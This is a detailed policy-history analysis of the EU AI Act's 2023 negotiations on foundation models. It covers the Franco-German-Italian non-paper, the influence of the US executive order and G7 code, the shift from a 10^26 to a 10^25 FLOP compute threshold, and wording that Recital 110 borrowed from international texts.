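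Even Aleph Alpha had accepted binding duties shortly before the G7 code appeared. On 24 October it signed the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) with the forum, which represents AI associations, and the start-ups Lengoo and Nyonic. The signatories disliked the Presidency's use of compute to define the upper tier but were "not opposed to a multi-tiered approach". They proposed documentation and internal red-teaming for all foundation models, plus outside red-teaming and independent audits for closed models. Exempting open models from these extra duties would have suited companies that published theirs. Still, the proposal would have required much more of developers than the non-paper issued 25 days later.

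There is less public evidence about individual ministers. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, was in the United States to coordinate AI policy when the G7 agreed on the code, according to Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023). He therefore probably knew the code well, but this doesn't show that he used it to argue against EU rules. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, called the Parliament's position "excessive" in an interview with Politico. AI Business' *France* quotes his reason, that Europe should develop its own dialogue systems and not merely host foreign ones.

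Meyer (2023) reported in the Fortune article *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that Cédric O, a former French digital minister and close ally of Macron, was leading Mistral's lobbying. Meyer suggested that domestic companies were the likely motive for both the French and the German positions. The evidence about Barrot and O thus concerns the prospects of European companies, not the G7's work.

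### Replies from the Commission and the Parliament

On 30 October, nearly three weeks before the non-paper, the European Commission wrote in a press release that the G7 principles and code would "complement, at international level, the legally binding rules" that EU lawmakers were completing. It also described the international commitments as consistent with those rules. Companies could follow the code anywhere in the world, and in the EU they would also have to obey the AI Act.

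The three governments had endorsed the code as G7 members, so the Commission could point out that nobody had presented it as an alternative to legislation at the time. The non-paper's phrase "in the meantime" recalls the stopgap code that Vestager had promoted in May. However, her code was to last only until the law took effect, while the three governments wanted the law itself to rely on codes until experience justified sanctions.

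Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, had argued against relying on voluntary promises even earlier. In October he told Le Monde that he saw no contradiction between the British summit and the AI Act, but that voluntary commitments were not enough, "as we have seen with social networks". He added that large companies had an interest in discussing distant, existential dangers because this drew attention away from more immediate problems.

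Members of the Parliament rejected the non-paper within days. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, wrote that the Parliament could not accept the proposal, according to Meyer. He argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament wanted in the Act. If the three governments agreed that developers should do these things, the remaining question was whether anyone could force them to. A parliamentary official told Euractiv that the non-paper was "a declaration of war" (*France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023).

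Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations alongside Tudorache, made the clearest statement by an EU negotiator about the international initiatives. At a conference in Brussels on 15 November, he said the negotiators felt "the urge to come to an agreement". IAPP reports that he said the EU was paying attention to moves elsewhere, including the US order, the UK summit and the G7 code. He wanted the EU to "put our chip on the table" on regulation and protecting fundamental rights.

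Benifei was a participant speaking at the time, so his statement is good evidence that the initiatives added to the pressure to finish, but it doesn't show that they affected what the negotiators wrote. He also had other reasons to hurry, since European elections were due in June 2024 and a delay might have left the Act to a new Parliament. According to Agence Europe, he told journalists the same day that the negotiators might resolve the dispute by leaving the details on foundation models to implementing acts and a future AI body, though this was "not the desired scenario". So he was considering a weaker text despite the international attention he had described.

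By 21 November, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) saw no prospect of a qualified majority in the Council for binding rules on foundation models. A blocking minority requires at least four governments, but France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's population, so they needed only one more. The Spanish Presidency said that it appreciated the three governments' contribution and would continue to seek an agreement.

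### Campaigners and the US order

In late November 2023, researchers, think tanks and civil-society groups published a letter supporting the Spanish Presidency's approach. A report of the letter is dated 29 November (*Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks*, 2023). *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*, published by the Open Markets Institute, a signatory, places the EU's plans "amidst a growing number of global AI governance non-regulatory efforts", listing the G7 code, the US order, and the British and American AI safety institutes as examples. It describes Europe, by contrast, as being in "a unique position to enforce the first horizontal regulation on AI".

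The signatories thought the foreign initiatives left a gap that the EU could fill. They described this as an opportunity for Europe, which comes close to saying that the initiatives made EU law more necessary, but they did not say so explicitly. They also called the US order "non-regulatory", which is too strong because the order included reporting duties.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, used the US order differently. Its *Miles Apart* (2023), published three days after the non-paper, compares five texts: the non-paper, the US order, the Spanish Presidency's compromise proposal, and the adopted positions of the Parliament and the Council. A table lists 25 possible provisions and marks whether each text includes them fully, partly or not at all. The provisions cover safety duties such as red-teaming and audits, monitoring of compute,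 the powers of a governance body, codes of conduct and information sharing.

The institute concluded that the non-paper had the fewest provisions of the five. It fell below even the "minimal standard" of the US order and contained none of the safety obligations in the earlier EU proposals. This argument was effective against governments that worried about regulating more strictly than the United States, because it suggested they now wanted to regulate less strictly than it did.

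The comparison depends on what the institute chose to count. Eight rows concern the powers and procedures of a governance body, so a proposal with light enforcement was bound to score badly. Other rows cover duties in the US order that were unlikely to appear in a short European paper, such as reporting who holds the model weights and monitoring large computing clusters. The count also leaves out how many developers each text would cover. The three governments wanted a model card for every foundation model, while the US order applied to a small group of very large models and had developers report to the government, not the public.

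On safety testing, however, the institute had a valid point. The US order obliged covered companies to report the results of red-team tests, whereas under the non-paper developers would have had to report them only if model cards were required to include them. The institute was open about its interest in the outcome. Stanford CRFM lists it among the civil-society groups that firmly supported requirements for foundation models, and Meyer reports that its president, Max Tegmark, was arguing publicly with Cédric O about lobbying by former ministers.

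Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, also used the US order to criticise Europe. On 5 December, he wrote in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) that "even the US government" had reversed its deregulatory stance by requiring companies to notify it of their safety tests. He argued that the non-paper would shift costs from the largest developers to the thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that used their models, and asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. He also claimed that the proposal had no external check. This was an overstatement, since the governance body could have checked the model cards, but he was right that the body could not initially have punished anyone.

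A similar contrast appears in a Bundestag document, which says that the German government had apparently failed to win support for mandatory safety tests, while the United States had already made tests obligatory by executive order. If this account is accurate, Germany was seeking mandatory tests in one forum shortly before it opposed binding rules for foundation models in another. The claim about the United States is overstated, because the order's interim duty covered only tests that companies had already carried out.

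Supporters of the AI Act described the US order in incompatible ways. The letter's signatories called it non-regulatory to emphasise Europe's chance to lead, while the Future of Life Institute and Bareis treated it as real regulation to argue that Europe was falling behind. Both descriptions were possible because the order made reporting mandatory but imposed few other duties.

Critics of self-regulation could also point to recent experience within Europe. At a German press briefing on 7 December (Science Media Center, 2023), one expert recalled that Elon Musk had withdrawn Twitter from a voluntary arrangement when he no longer wanted to take part. Companies could abandon a code of conduct for foundation models in the same way. This objection applies less to model cards, which the non-paper would have made compulsory, than to the rest of the scheme.

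Stanford CRFM tried to reconcile the sides. Its proposal of 1 December took "direct inspiration" from the Parliament's position, the G7 code, the US order and scientific research. The researchers noted that the Parliament, Spain and the three dissenting governments all accepted transparency duties, and they based the lower tier on these duties. They traced the upper tier's internal red-teaming directly to the US order. CRFM thus drew binding duties from the international texts, but its proposal came from outside the negotiations and does not show that the negotiators used those texts in the same way.

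### Did the US order reassure the reluctant governments?

Some observers, including Pouget (2023), expected the order to make an EU agreement easier. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published his article, *Biden’s AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU*, two days after President Biden signed the order. He explained that some member states feared EU-only rules would slow down companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha and favour American ones. They also suspected that the leading American companies wanted strict rules to keep competitors out, and doubted that the US government would ever restrict its own industry.

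Pouget argued that the White House commitments had been "cold comfort" to Europeans because they were voluntary. He saw the executive order as a step towards enforceable requirements, and said it showed EU governments that they were "not acting alone". He also thought EU negotiators could use its definitions and reporting duties as a reference. He acknowledged that the order had to work within existing presidential powers and that legislation from Congress remained crucial.

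The order does not seem to have reassured the worried governments, since they became less willing to accept binding rules after 30 October, not more. Ten days after the order, France, Germany and Italy turned against the tiers that had drawn broad support in October.

The order did not necessarily cause their change of position. Macron and Mistral had objected earlier, and the Presidency circulated its draft obligations only in early November, which gave opponents specific duties to reject. The three governments might have resisted even harder without the order. Pouget had claimed only that confidence in the United States "could help" to ease their concerns. The dates do show that any reassurance was too weak to keep the EU's three largest members behind the Presidency's plan.

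Executive Order 14110 left American companies free to release their models, while the Presidency's plan placed duties on every foundation model developer in the EU, including small ones. A French minister comparing the two could reasonably conclude that Europe would still go much further than the United States.

Even without the US order, European developers would not have faced the AI Act's rules alone in their own market, because the Act would also bind American companies whenever they supplied their models in the EU. This weakened the argument against acting alone, but left a narrower competitive problem for European start-ups. Large companies can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more customers, and a start-up that sells mostly in Europe can't avoid the rules by concentrating on other markets.

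The US government had made a similar argument to the EU a few weeks before the order. The Next Web's *EU’s AI Act will hurt smaller companies, US warns* (6 October 2023) described a State Department analysis of the Parliament's text that Bloomberg had obtained. According to the Bloomberg report, reprinted as Borneo Bulletin's *EU’s AI policy will only benefit ‘Big Tech’, US warns*, the department called some of the Parliament's rules "vague or undefined" and warned that they would favour companies that could afford to comply. American officials preferred to regulate the risks of how people use models rather than how companies develop them. They had sent their European counterparts suggested line-by-line edits to some provisions.

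The non-paper also says that regulation should concentrate on uses. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that some EU member states had raised some of the same concerns. But the original AI Act already concentrated on uses, and French companies and politicians had their own reasons to defend that approach. The documents show that Washington pressed for lighter rules on models, but not that France, Germany or Italy took the argument from Washington.

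American policy was also divided, so EU governments could find support in Washington for either side of their own dispute. In May, Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Risks Divide Biden Administration Over EU's AI Rules* (2023) reported that some White House and Commerce Department officials supported the EU's strong measures on products such as ChatGPT, while national security officials and some in the State Department feared a loss of competitiveness. Five months later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report how they trained and secured their models, even though the State Department had just criticised the European Parliament for concentrating on how models were developed.

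### Macron's criticism and the end of the order

Macron still described the EU as more restrictive than its competitors after the political deal of December 2023. "I think it's not a good idea," he said of the new rules in Toulouse on 11 December, according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). He said Europe was far behind the Americans and the Chinese and risked regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He pointed out that Britain would not have the same restrictions, and warned that the EU would have to revisit the rules if it lost leading companies because of them.

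These remarks are among the best evidence that the order had not settled French concerns. Six weeks after President Biden signed it, Macron was still arguing that the EU was putting its companies at a disadvantage. However, he was speaking at an innovation event, and his government later voted for the law.

Vestager answered him in January. ANSA (2024) reports that she accepted that European companies had less access to venture capital than their American rivals. But she said that regulation "creates market confidence" and that investment and public use of the technology had to follow. Her argument did not depend on the United States adopting similar rules. ANSA also notes that Italy had supported the French position only "initially", so the group of three had weakened.

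President Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 removed the main evidence for Pouget's claim that the EU was not acting alone. DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025) reported that US Vice President JD Vance attacked the EU's "massive regulations" on technology at an AI summit in Paris the following month. Macron called for simpler rules across the EU at the same summit. France, Germany and the EU signed the summit's statement on AI, but the United States and Britain did not, according to Pinsent Masons.

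In 2023 the order was in force and the next presidential election was a year away, so the later revocation doesn't change what the order meant to negotiators at the time. The revocation supports the governments that doubted whether American restrictions would last, as well as Pouget's own warning about the need for legislation. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than six months after the US reporting requirement ended.

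## Did the US reporting threshold set the EU's compute threshold?

The US reporting threshold may well have influenced the EU's first compute threshold, but it did not determine the one the EU adopted. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 applied its reporting duty to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Spanish Presidency's draft of 28 November used the same figure, in FLOP, to identify the models that would face the AI Act's heavier duties. By 6 December the EU figure was 10^25, and it stayed there in the final law.

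### The American figures

The US order's general threshold of 10^26 counted both integer and floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the interim threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

The separate duty to report large computing clusters applied to machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. This is a measure of speed, whereas the model thresholds count the total operations used in training. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that size would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations, but it would take longer in practice because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum throughout a training run.

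People often confuse computing speed with total computation. The EU threshold counts total operations, but *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), an early legal analysis of the EU deal, defines FLOPs in a footnote as operations per second.

### What the numbers mean for real models

For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

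training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction. It performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six.

Meta trained Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is roughly a twelfth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of the general American one. It is about eight times the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

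OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo the think tank wrote shortly before the last trilogue, used a figure of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one, so on this estimate the EU presumption covered GPT-4, but the model was below the US reporting threshold.

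The formula also shows why a compute threshold differs from a limit on a model's size. A developer that halves the parameters and doubles the training data uses the same compute. Kutterer warned that smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones. Such a model would still cross the threshold if it were trained on enough data. A 70-billion-parameter model would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 24 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as Meta used for Llama 2.

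Developers can also calculate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the speed of the chips by how long they ran. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models includes both this method and one based on the model's architecture.

### The drafts of 28 November and 6 December

The Presidency's October plan had a compute presumption but no numerical threshold. The Council of the European Union note of 28 November added one. Under the note's Article A, a model would fall into the upper tier if it had high-impact capabilities, if it had a significant impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, or if the AI Office decided that it was equivalent to such models.

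Numerical thresholds made the first two routes easier to apply. A model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and a model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU was presumed to have a significant market impact. A popular model could thus enter the upper tier even if its capabilities were ordinary.

The US order had no equivalent of the business-user test. The Presidency had proposed the same figure in October, in its separate category for very widely used AI systems, and now applied it to models. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), also dated October, recommended that negotiators reject that category and warned that thresholds "might not be the best proxies for measuring risk" in such a young field.

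Draft v4 of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, changed the classification rules substantially.

| Rule | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute that counts | The amount used for training | The cumulative amount used for training |
| 10,000 business users | Separate presumption leading to the upper tier | One of several criteria for the Commission to consider when it designates a model |
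| Changes to the thresholds | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |
| Notification | Within two weeks of meeting the criteria | Also within two weeks of learning that the model will meet them |

The word "cumulative" makes it harder for a company to stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. A recital in the final Act lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities that count toward the total. The earlier notification date reflects the fact that companies reserve computing resources for large models in advance, so they know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold.

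The change from implementing to delegated acts was a concession to the Parliament. National governments supervise implementing acts through committees, whereas either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act. In the November note, the Presidency said it intended to insist on implementing acts because they involved member states more, but would have to give way in some cases. Pouget had suggested on 1 November that the EU could imitate the US order's flexibility by leaving details to either kind of act. But the EU already used both, and its institutions were arguing about which to choose before and after the order.

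The December draft also shows signs of haste. One provision still refers to "points a) and b)" as two separate tests, although the drafters had deleted the old point (b) on market reach.

### Possible sources of the 10^26 figure

The dates support the idea that the EU borrowed the figure. The Presidency gave no number on 17 October or in its draft of 5 November. On 28 November, 29 days after President Biden signed the order, the Presidency proposed the American number. EU negotiators knew about the order, since Brando Benifei had mentioned it publicly on 15 November.

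The annex to the December draft, which lists criteria for designating models, contains a smaller clue. One criterion is the type of data a model takes in and produces, and the example in brackets is "biological sequences". This is an odd example for a general law on AI products, and the US order had singled out the same kind of data. Someone involved in the drafting had probably read the order or the research on biological risks behind it.

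However, the 10^26 FLOP figure predates the order. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper that Kutterer quotes, gave it as an example of a level above which a model might have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Officials in Washington and Brussels could both have taken the figure from that paper.

The Presidency could also have reached 10^26 without the US order, from its own October criterion that the threshold should match the compute expected of the best models released in 2024 or 2025. GPT-4 had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an official who wanted a round number could have assumed that a successor would use five times as much and chosen 10^26.

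The Future Society described the exact EU thresholds as "hotly debated", with proposals ranging from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. Kutterer gives the same range but cites The Future Society for it, so her account is not independent. If negotiators discussed several powers of ten across this range, a match with the American figure is less surprising, but that doesn't explain why the Presidency chose the highest.

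The EU draft borrows little of the order's wording. The order counts integer as well as floating-point operations, while the EU draft counts only floating-point operations. The Presidency also left out the order's lower threshold for biological models and its threshold for computing clusters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 copies the order much more closely. It covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", which repeats the order's phrase.

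Another match shows how easily such numbers can agree by chance. In July 2025 the Commission adopted 10^23 FLOP as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, which is also the US threshold for biological models. The two thresholds have unrelated purposes. The Commission's draft guidelines had also used a different number, 10^22, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Act's own recital better explains the Commission's figure. It treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose, and the guidelines' annex has a section on the compute needed to train models of about that size.

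It is also unclear which EU institution first proposed 10^26, and whether the figure was already in the compromise text that the Commission circulated on 19 November. In January 2024, Kutterer described the Commission's proposals as "not publicly available". The heading of the December draft marks changes against "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission, and not only the Presidency, was producing versions of these articles. If the 19 November text contained the figure, the Commission had chosen it within three weeks of the US order; otherwise, someone added it over the next nine days.

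The order probably made 10^26 an obvious figure for negotiators to try, because another government had just put it into law. But the match doesn't prove that they took the figure from the order, given the older paper and the Presidency's own criterion.

### The reduction to 10^25

Neither draft explains its choice of number. Kutterer reports the range under discussion and the final result, but not who proposed 10^25 or why. She found it unclear how the lower threshold related to the "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" in the July paper.

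The European Commission explained in its question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that the threshold should capture the most advanced models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded so far. The Commission gave this explanation more than a year after the deal, and it doesn't settle whose argument prevailed in December 2023.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have excluded every known model from the compute presumption, which may explain why it was lowered to 10^25. The Future Society, a think tank, found no model above 10^26 and only two above 10^25, GPT-4 and an Inflection model whose figure it had not confirmed. Yet the November draft defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and GPT-4 plainly met that definition. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 made the presumption consistent with the definition.

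Removing the business-user presumption made this more pressing. Under the November draft, GPT-4 could have qualified for the upper tier because of how many business users it had. Without that presumption, a threshold of 10^26 would have left the tier empty until the AI Office designated a model or a company trained a much larger one.

The Future Society also pressed for a lower threshold, recommending stricter binding duties from 10^24 FLOP. It complained of "unreasonably high thresholds" among the proposals then under discussion. To show that developers could afford such duties, it estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the Parliament's position, the strictest version being considered.

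| Training compute | Known private-sector models from this level to the next | Estimated investment at this level | Compliance cost as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 8 | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2, one unconfirmed | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | €1.99 billion | 0.07% |

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for other models. The Commission's document cites a later estimate, by the research group Epoch AI, that training a model at 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. The same compliance work would come to a few per cent of that. The think tank presented its figures as rough estimates, and in absolute terms they are modest, at a little over €800,000 for a model at 10^24 FLOP. About €360,000 of this was for documentation and quality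 management, and most of the rest was for three months of internal evaluations by a five-person team.

The same memo identified six developers above 10^24 FLOP, none of them European: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 therefore placed no immediate burden on Mistral or Aleph Alpha. A successful European start-up might have reached 10,000 business users before it reached 10^25 FLOP, so removing the presumption based on user numbers may have mattered more to France and Germany than the lower compute threshold.

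Stanford CRFM had recommended that the law base the upper tier on a model's demonstrated impact on society rather than compute, and leave the AI Office to set the threshold. The Office could have counted a model's paying customers, the applications built on it or the people using those applications. The negotiators kept some such measures as secondary criteria but made compute the automatic test.

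One advantage of compute is that a developer knows it before release, when a model has no users to count yet. The policy paper *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute on practical grounds, as an imperfect measure but one of the best available for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny. These practical reasons also explain how the US and the EU could have chosen compute independently, even if one influenced the other's initial threshold.

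The new figure did not change in the final negotiations. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a Euractiv report on 7 December that models above 10^25 would automatically count as systemic. Agence Europe gave the same threshold in its account of the political deal.

### A reporting duty and a rebuttable presumption

The thresholds also had different legal effects. A company whose model crossed the American threshold only had to report to the government, and the order gave it no procedure for arguing that the model was harmless.

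In the EU, a provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission and can then argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, as Pinsent Masons explains. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier. The provider has continuing duties to evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

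The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, so keeping training compute just under 10^25 doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid the upper tier. Under the US order's interim rule, whether a developer had to report a model depended only on the compute threshold.

Kutterer compares the right of rebuttal to a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, which lets companies contest their designation as "gatekeepers". The Presidency's October plan already included a right of rebuttal. This right therefore has a clear European precedent, even if the threshold figure of 10^26 came from the US.

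A threshold set too low would have produced unnecessary reports in the US, but in the EU it can place lasting safety duties on a company whose model poses little danger, unless the company persuades the Commission otherwise. Although this would normally favor a higher threshold, the EU chose the lower one because it wanted its rules to cover the best models already on the market, whereas the general US threshold was meant for models that nobody had yet built.

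### Both thresholds after 2023

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold it used to trigger reports to the federal government, 10^26 operations, remains in state law. California's 2025 law and New York's RAISE Act both use it to define the models they cover, and both place continuing safety duties on large developers, including publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. Like the EU, California also counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning.

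The EU still used the 10^25 threshold in April 2026, when Bertuzzi reported for MLex that tens of models were likely to pass it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). In December 2023, The Future Society had counted no more than two models above the threshold, and in early 2025 the Commission had said that upper-tier models came from "a handful of companies". Exact counts of models above 10^25 or 10^26 are difficult because developers seldom disclose how much compute they use.

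France and Germany had been asking for a higher threshold since at least July 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The threshold would have applied to no European developer in 2023, but it had since become a concern for European industry. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had supported binding rules in 2023, also favoured a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

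The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a power included in the draft of 6 December. The final Act also requires it to update the thresholds when necessary, according to Pinsent Masons. Bertuzzi reported that, despite requests from experts and governments, the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review.

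Technical progress gives reasons both for and against raising the threshold. As computing becomes cheaper, more companies can train models above 10^25 FLOP, including models well behind the leaders, which favours a higher threshold. But better training methods also let developers achieve the same capabilities with less compute, so a higher threshold would miss more models that would once have counted as advanced. Kutterer predicted in January 2024 that such improvements would make a FLOP threshold "decay over time". *(Training) Compute Thresholds* discusses measuring "effective compute" instead, which adjusts the raw total for improvements in algorithms. The Commission could also keep 10^25 and add other thresholds.

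If the Commission instead raised the EU's threshold tenfold, the threshold would return to the Presidency's figure of 28 November 2023 and match those of California and New York.

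## Which words and duties in the AI Act match the international texts?

EU drafters copied wording from three international texts into the AI Act. Recital 110 contains most of the G7 code's list of risks and a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration, and the Act defines a floating-point operation in exactly the same words as the US order. The duties on developers are harder to trace, because several match requests in the voluntary texts but nearly every duty also has an older source within the EU.

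### The list of risks in Recital 110

A recital is a numbered paragraph that comes before the articles of an EU law. It explains the articles and helps courts interpret them, but it creates no duties. Recital 110 explains "systemic risk", which developers in the Act's upper tier must assess and reduce. The recital's earliest known version is in the draft of 6 December 2023, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*.

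The recital's third sentence cites "international approaches" that had identified a need to attend to certain risks and lists eight, but it does not name the approaches. The table compares this list with the Bletchley Declaration, the G7 code and the White House commitments of July 2023.

| Risk | International wording | EU recital | White House list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and loss of control | UK government: "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Same words | No item |
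| Weapons | G7: systems "can lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors" | "barriers to entry can be lowered"; omits non-state actors | Similar, without nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattacks | G7: "systems can enable vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Same words rearranged; omits defensive uses | Similar |
| Tools and physical systems | G7: "capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" | Same words | Similar, without critical infrastructure |
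| Self-replication | G7: "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Same words | Similar, without training other models |
| Bias | G7: "can give rise to harmful bias and discrimination" | Same words; omits breaches of privacy and other laws | Brief mention |
| Disinformation | G7: "the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" | Same words, in a rearranged sentence | No item |
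| Chain reactions | G7: "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | Same words | No item |

The last seven items follow the order of the G7 code. The item on chain reactions repeats 31 consecutive words from the code, and the item on self-replication is identical to the code's. The first item shares 14 consecutive words with the Bletchley Declaration, so the plural "approaches" is accurate.

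A missing comma shows that the EU's drafters worked from the G7 code and not from the White House list. In July, the White House wrote of "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the companies that joined in September, has the same punctuation. The G7 code omits the comma after "design", which turns two activities into "design acquisition". The comma is also missing from the EU's December draft and from the final law, as the European Commission's *Recital 110* shows. Two groups of officials are unlikely to have made the same error independently, so it is stronger evidence of copying than a shared concern about weapons.

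The G7 code refers to "the ways in which systems can enable" the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The EU drafters rearranged this phrase to remove "systems" and accidentally dropped "which" as well, so the published law reads "the ways in vulnerability discovery". They also reworked the item on weapons, where the G7 had written "advanced AI systems". The G7's wording fit the Act poorly because the Act distinguishes models from systems.

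The sentence that introduces the list also changed. In the G7 code, organisations should "devote attention" to the risks, and the December draft uses the same verb. The final law uses "pay attention", so the draft is slightly closer to the G7 code. The draft also has a stray "such" in "international approaches such have so far identified", which may be left over from a phrase that named examples, such as the G7 code, but could equally be a typing error.

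The EU drafters made some omissions that affect the meaning. They left out of their description of danger a remark, included in both the G7 and White House lists, that cyber capabilities can have defensive uses. That remark was useful to a company deciding what to remove from a model. The drafters also left out the G7's point about breaches of privacy and data-protection law, perhaps because EU law already covered them.

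The first two sentences of the recital have no counterpart in the G7 code. In the first, the drafters listed possible consequences of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal or false content. In the second, they listed factors that worsen these risks, including a model's reach, autonomy and access to tools, and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. The DSA is a likelier source for the first sentence, since it already required the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. The December draft also mentioned "otherwise harmful" content, but the negotiators later deleted that phrase.

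No document identifies the person who brought the list into the draft. A recital on training data is labelled "proposed by EP", meaning the European Parliament, but the recital on systemic risk has no such label. The most likely source is the European Commission, which took part in both sets of talks and posted the code, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), on its website the day it was published. The EU may therefore have borrowed some ideas from the code that it had contributed itself.

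The textual evidence strongly suggests that the AI Act's drafters borrowed from the international texts. The shared wording is unusual, the international texts came first, and the drafters credited "international approaches" without naming them.

The copied list fits awkwardly with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The G7 wrote its list for a broader purpose, to tell testers what to look for. *Lineage Entries*, a collection of commentaries on AI definitions by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, points out that older and simpler AI systems also discriminate and make errors. It reports that people working on the EU's code of practice debated whether such risks were "specific" to powerful models. A developer can therefore argue that the article doesn't cover bias, even though the recital lists it.

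### "High-impact capabilities" and frontier AI

The definition of the Act's upper tier closely resembles the British definition of frontier AI. The drafts of 28 November and 6 December define "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The Bletchley Declaration describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

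The British formula is slightly older than the declaration. White & Case, a law firm, quotes it from a UK government discussion paper of 25 October 2023. The Spanish Presidency had used a different test in its note to the ambassadors eight days earlier, which defined a "very capable" model as one that could do more than the best models then available.

The October wording covered only models that exceeded the best available, so GPT-4 would probably have stayed outside the upper tier. The White House commitments had excluded it in the same way. The Bletchley definition and the November draft also covered models that matched the best, so a model as capable as GPT-4 qualified under both. In about six weeks, the EU had thus moved from a test like the American one to a test like the British one, worded almost the same as the UK's.

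The drafters made one sensible change, replacing "today's most advanced models" with a reference to "recorded" capabilities. "Today's" works in a dated declaration, but in a law it would be unclear which day it meant. "Recorded" avoids this problem and lets the standard rise as models improve. It also suggests that somebody must have measured the capabilities, which fits the drafts' references to benchmarks and technical tools.

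The Commission and Spain both took part in the Bletchley summit, so the people drafting the EU text could easily have read the British definition. But "match or exceed" is an ordinary English phrase, and no EU document credits the UK with the definition. British influence is probable, though the evidence is weaker than for Recital 110.

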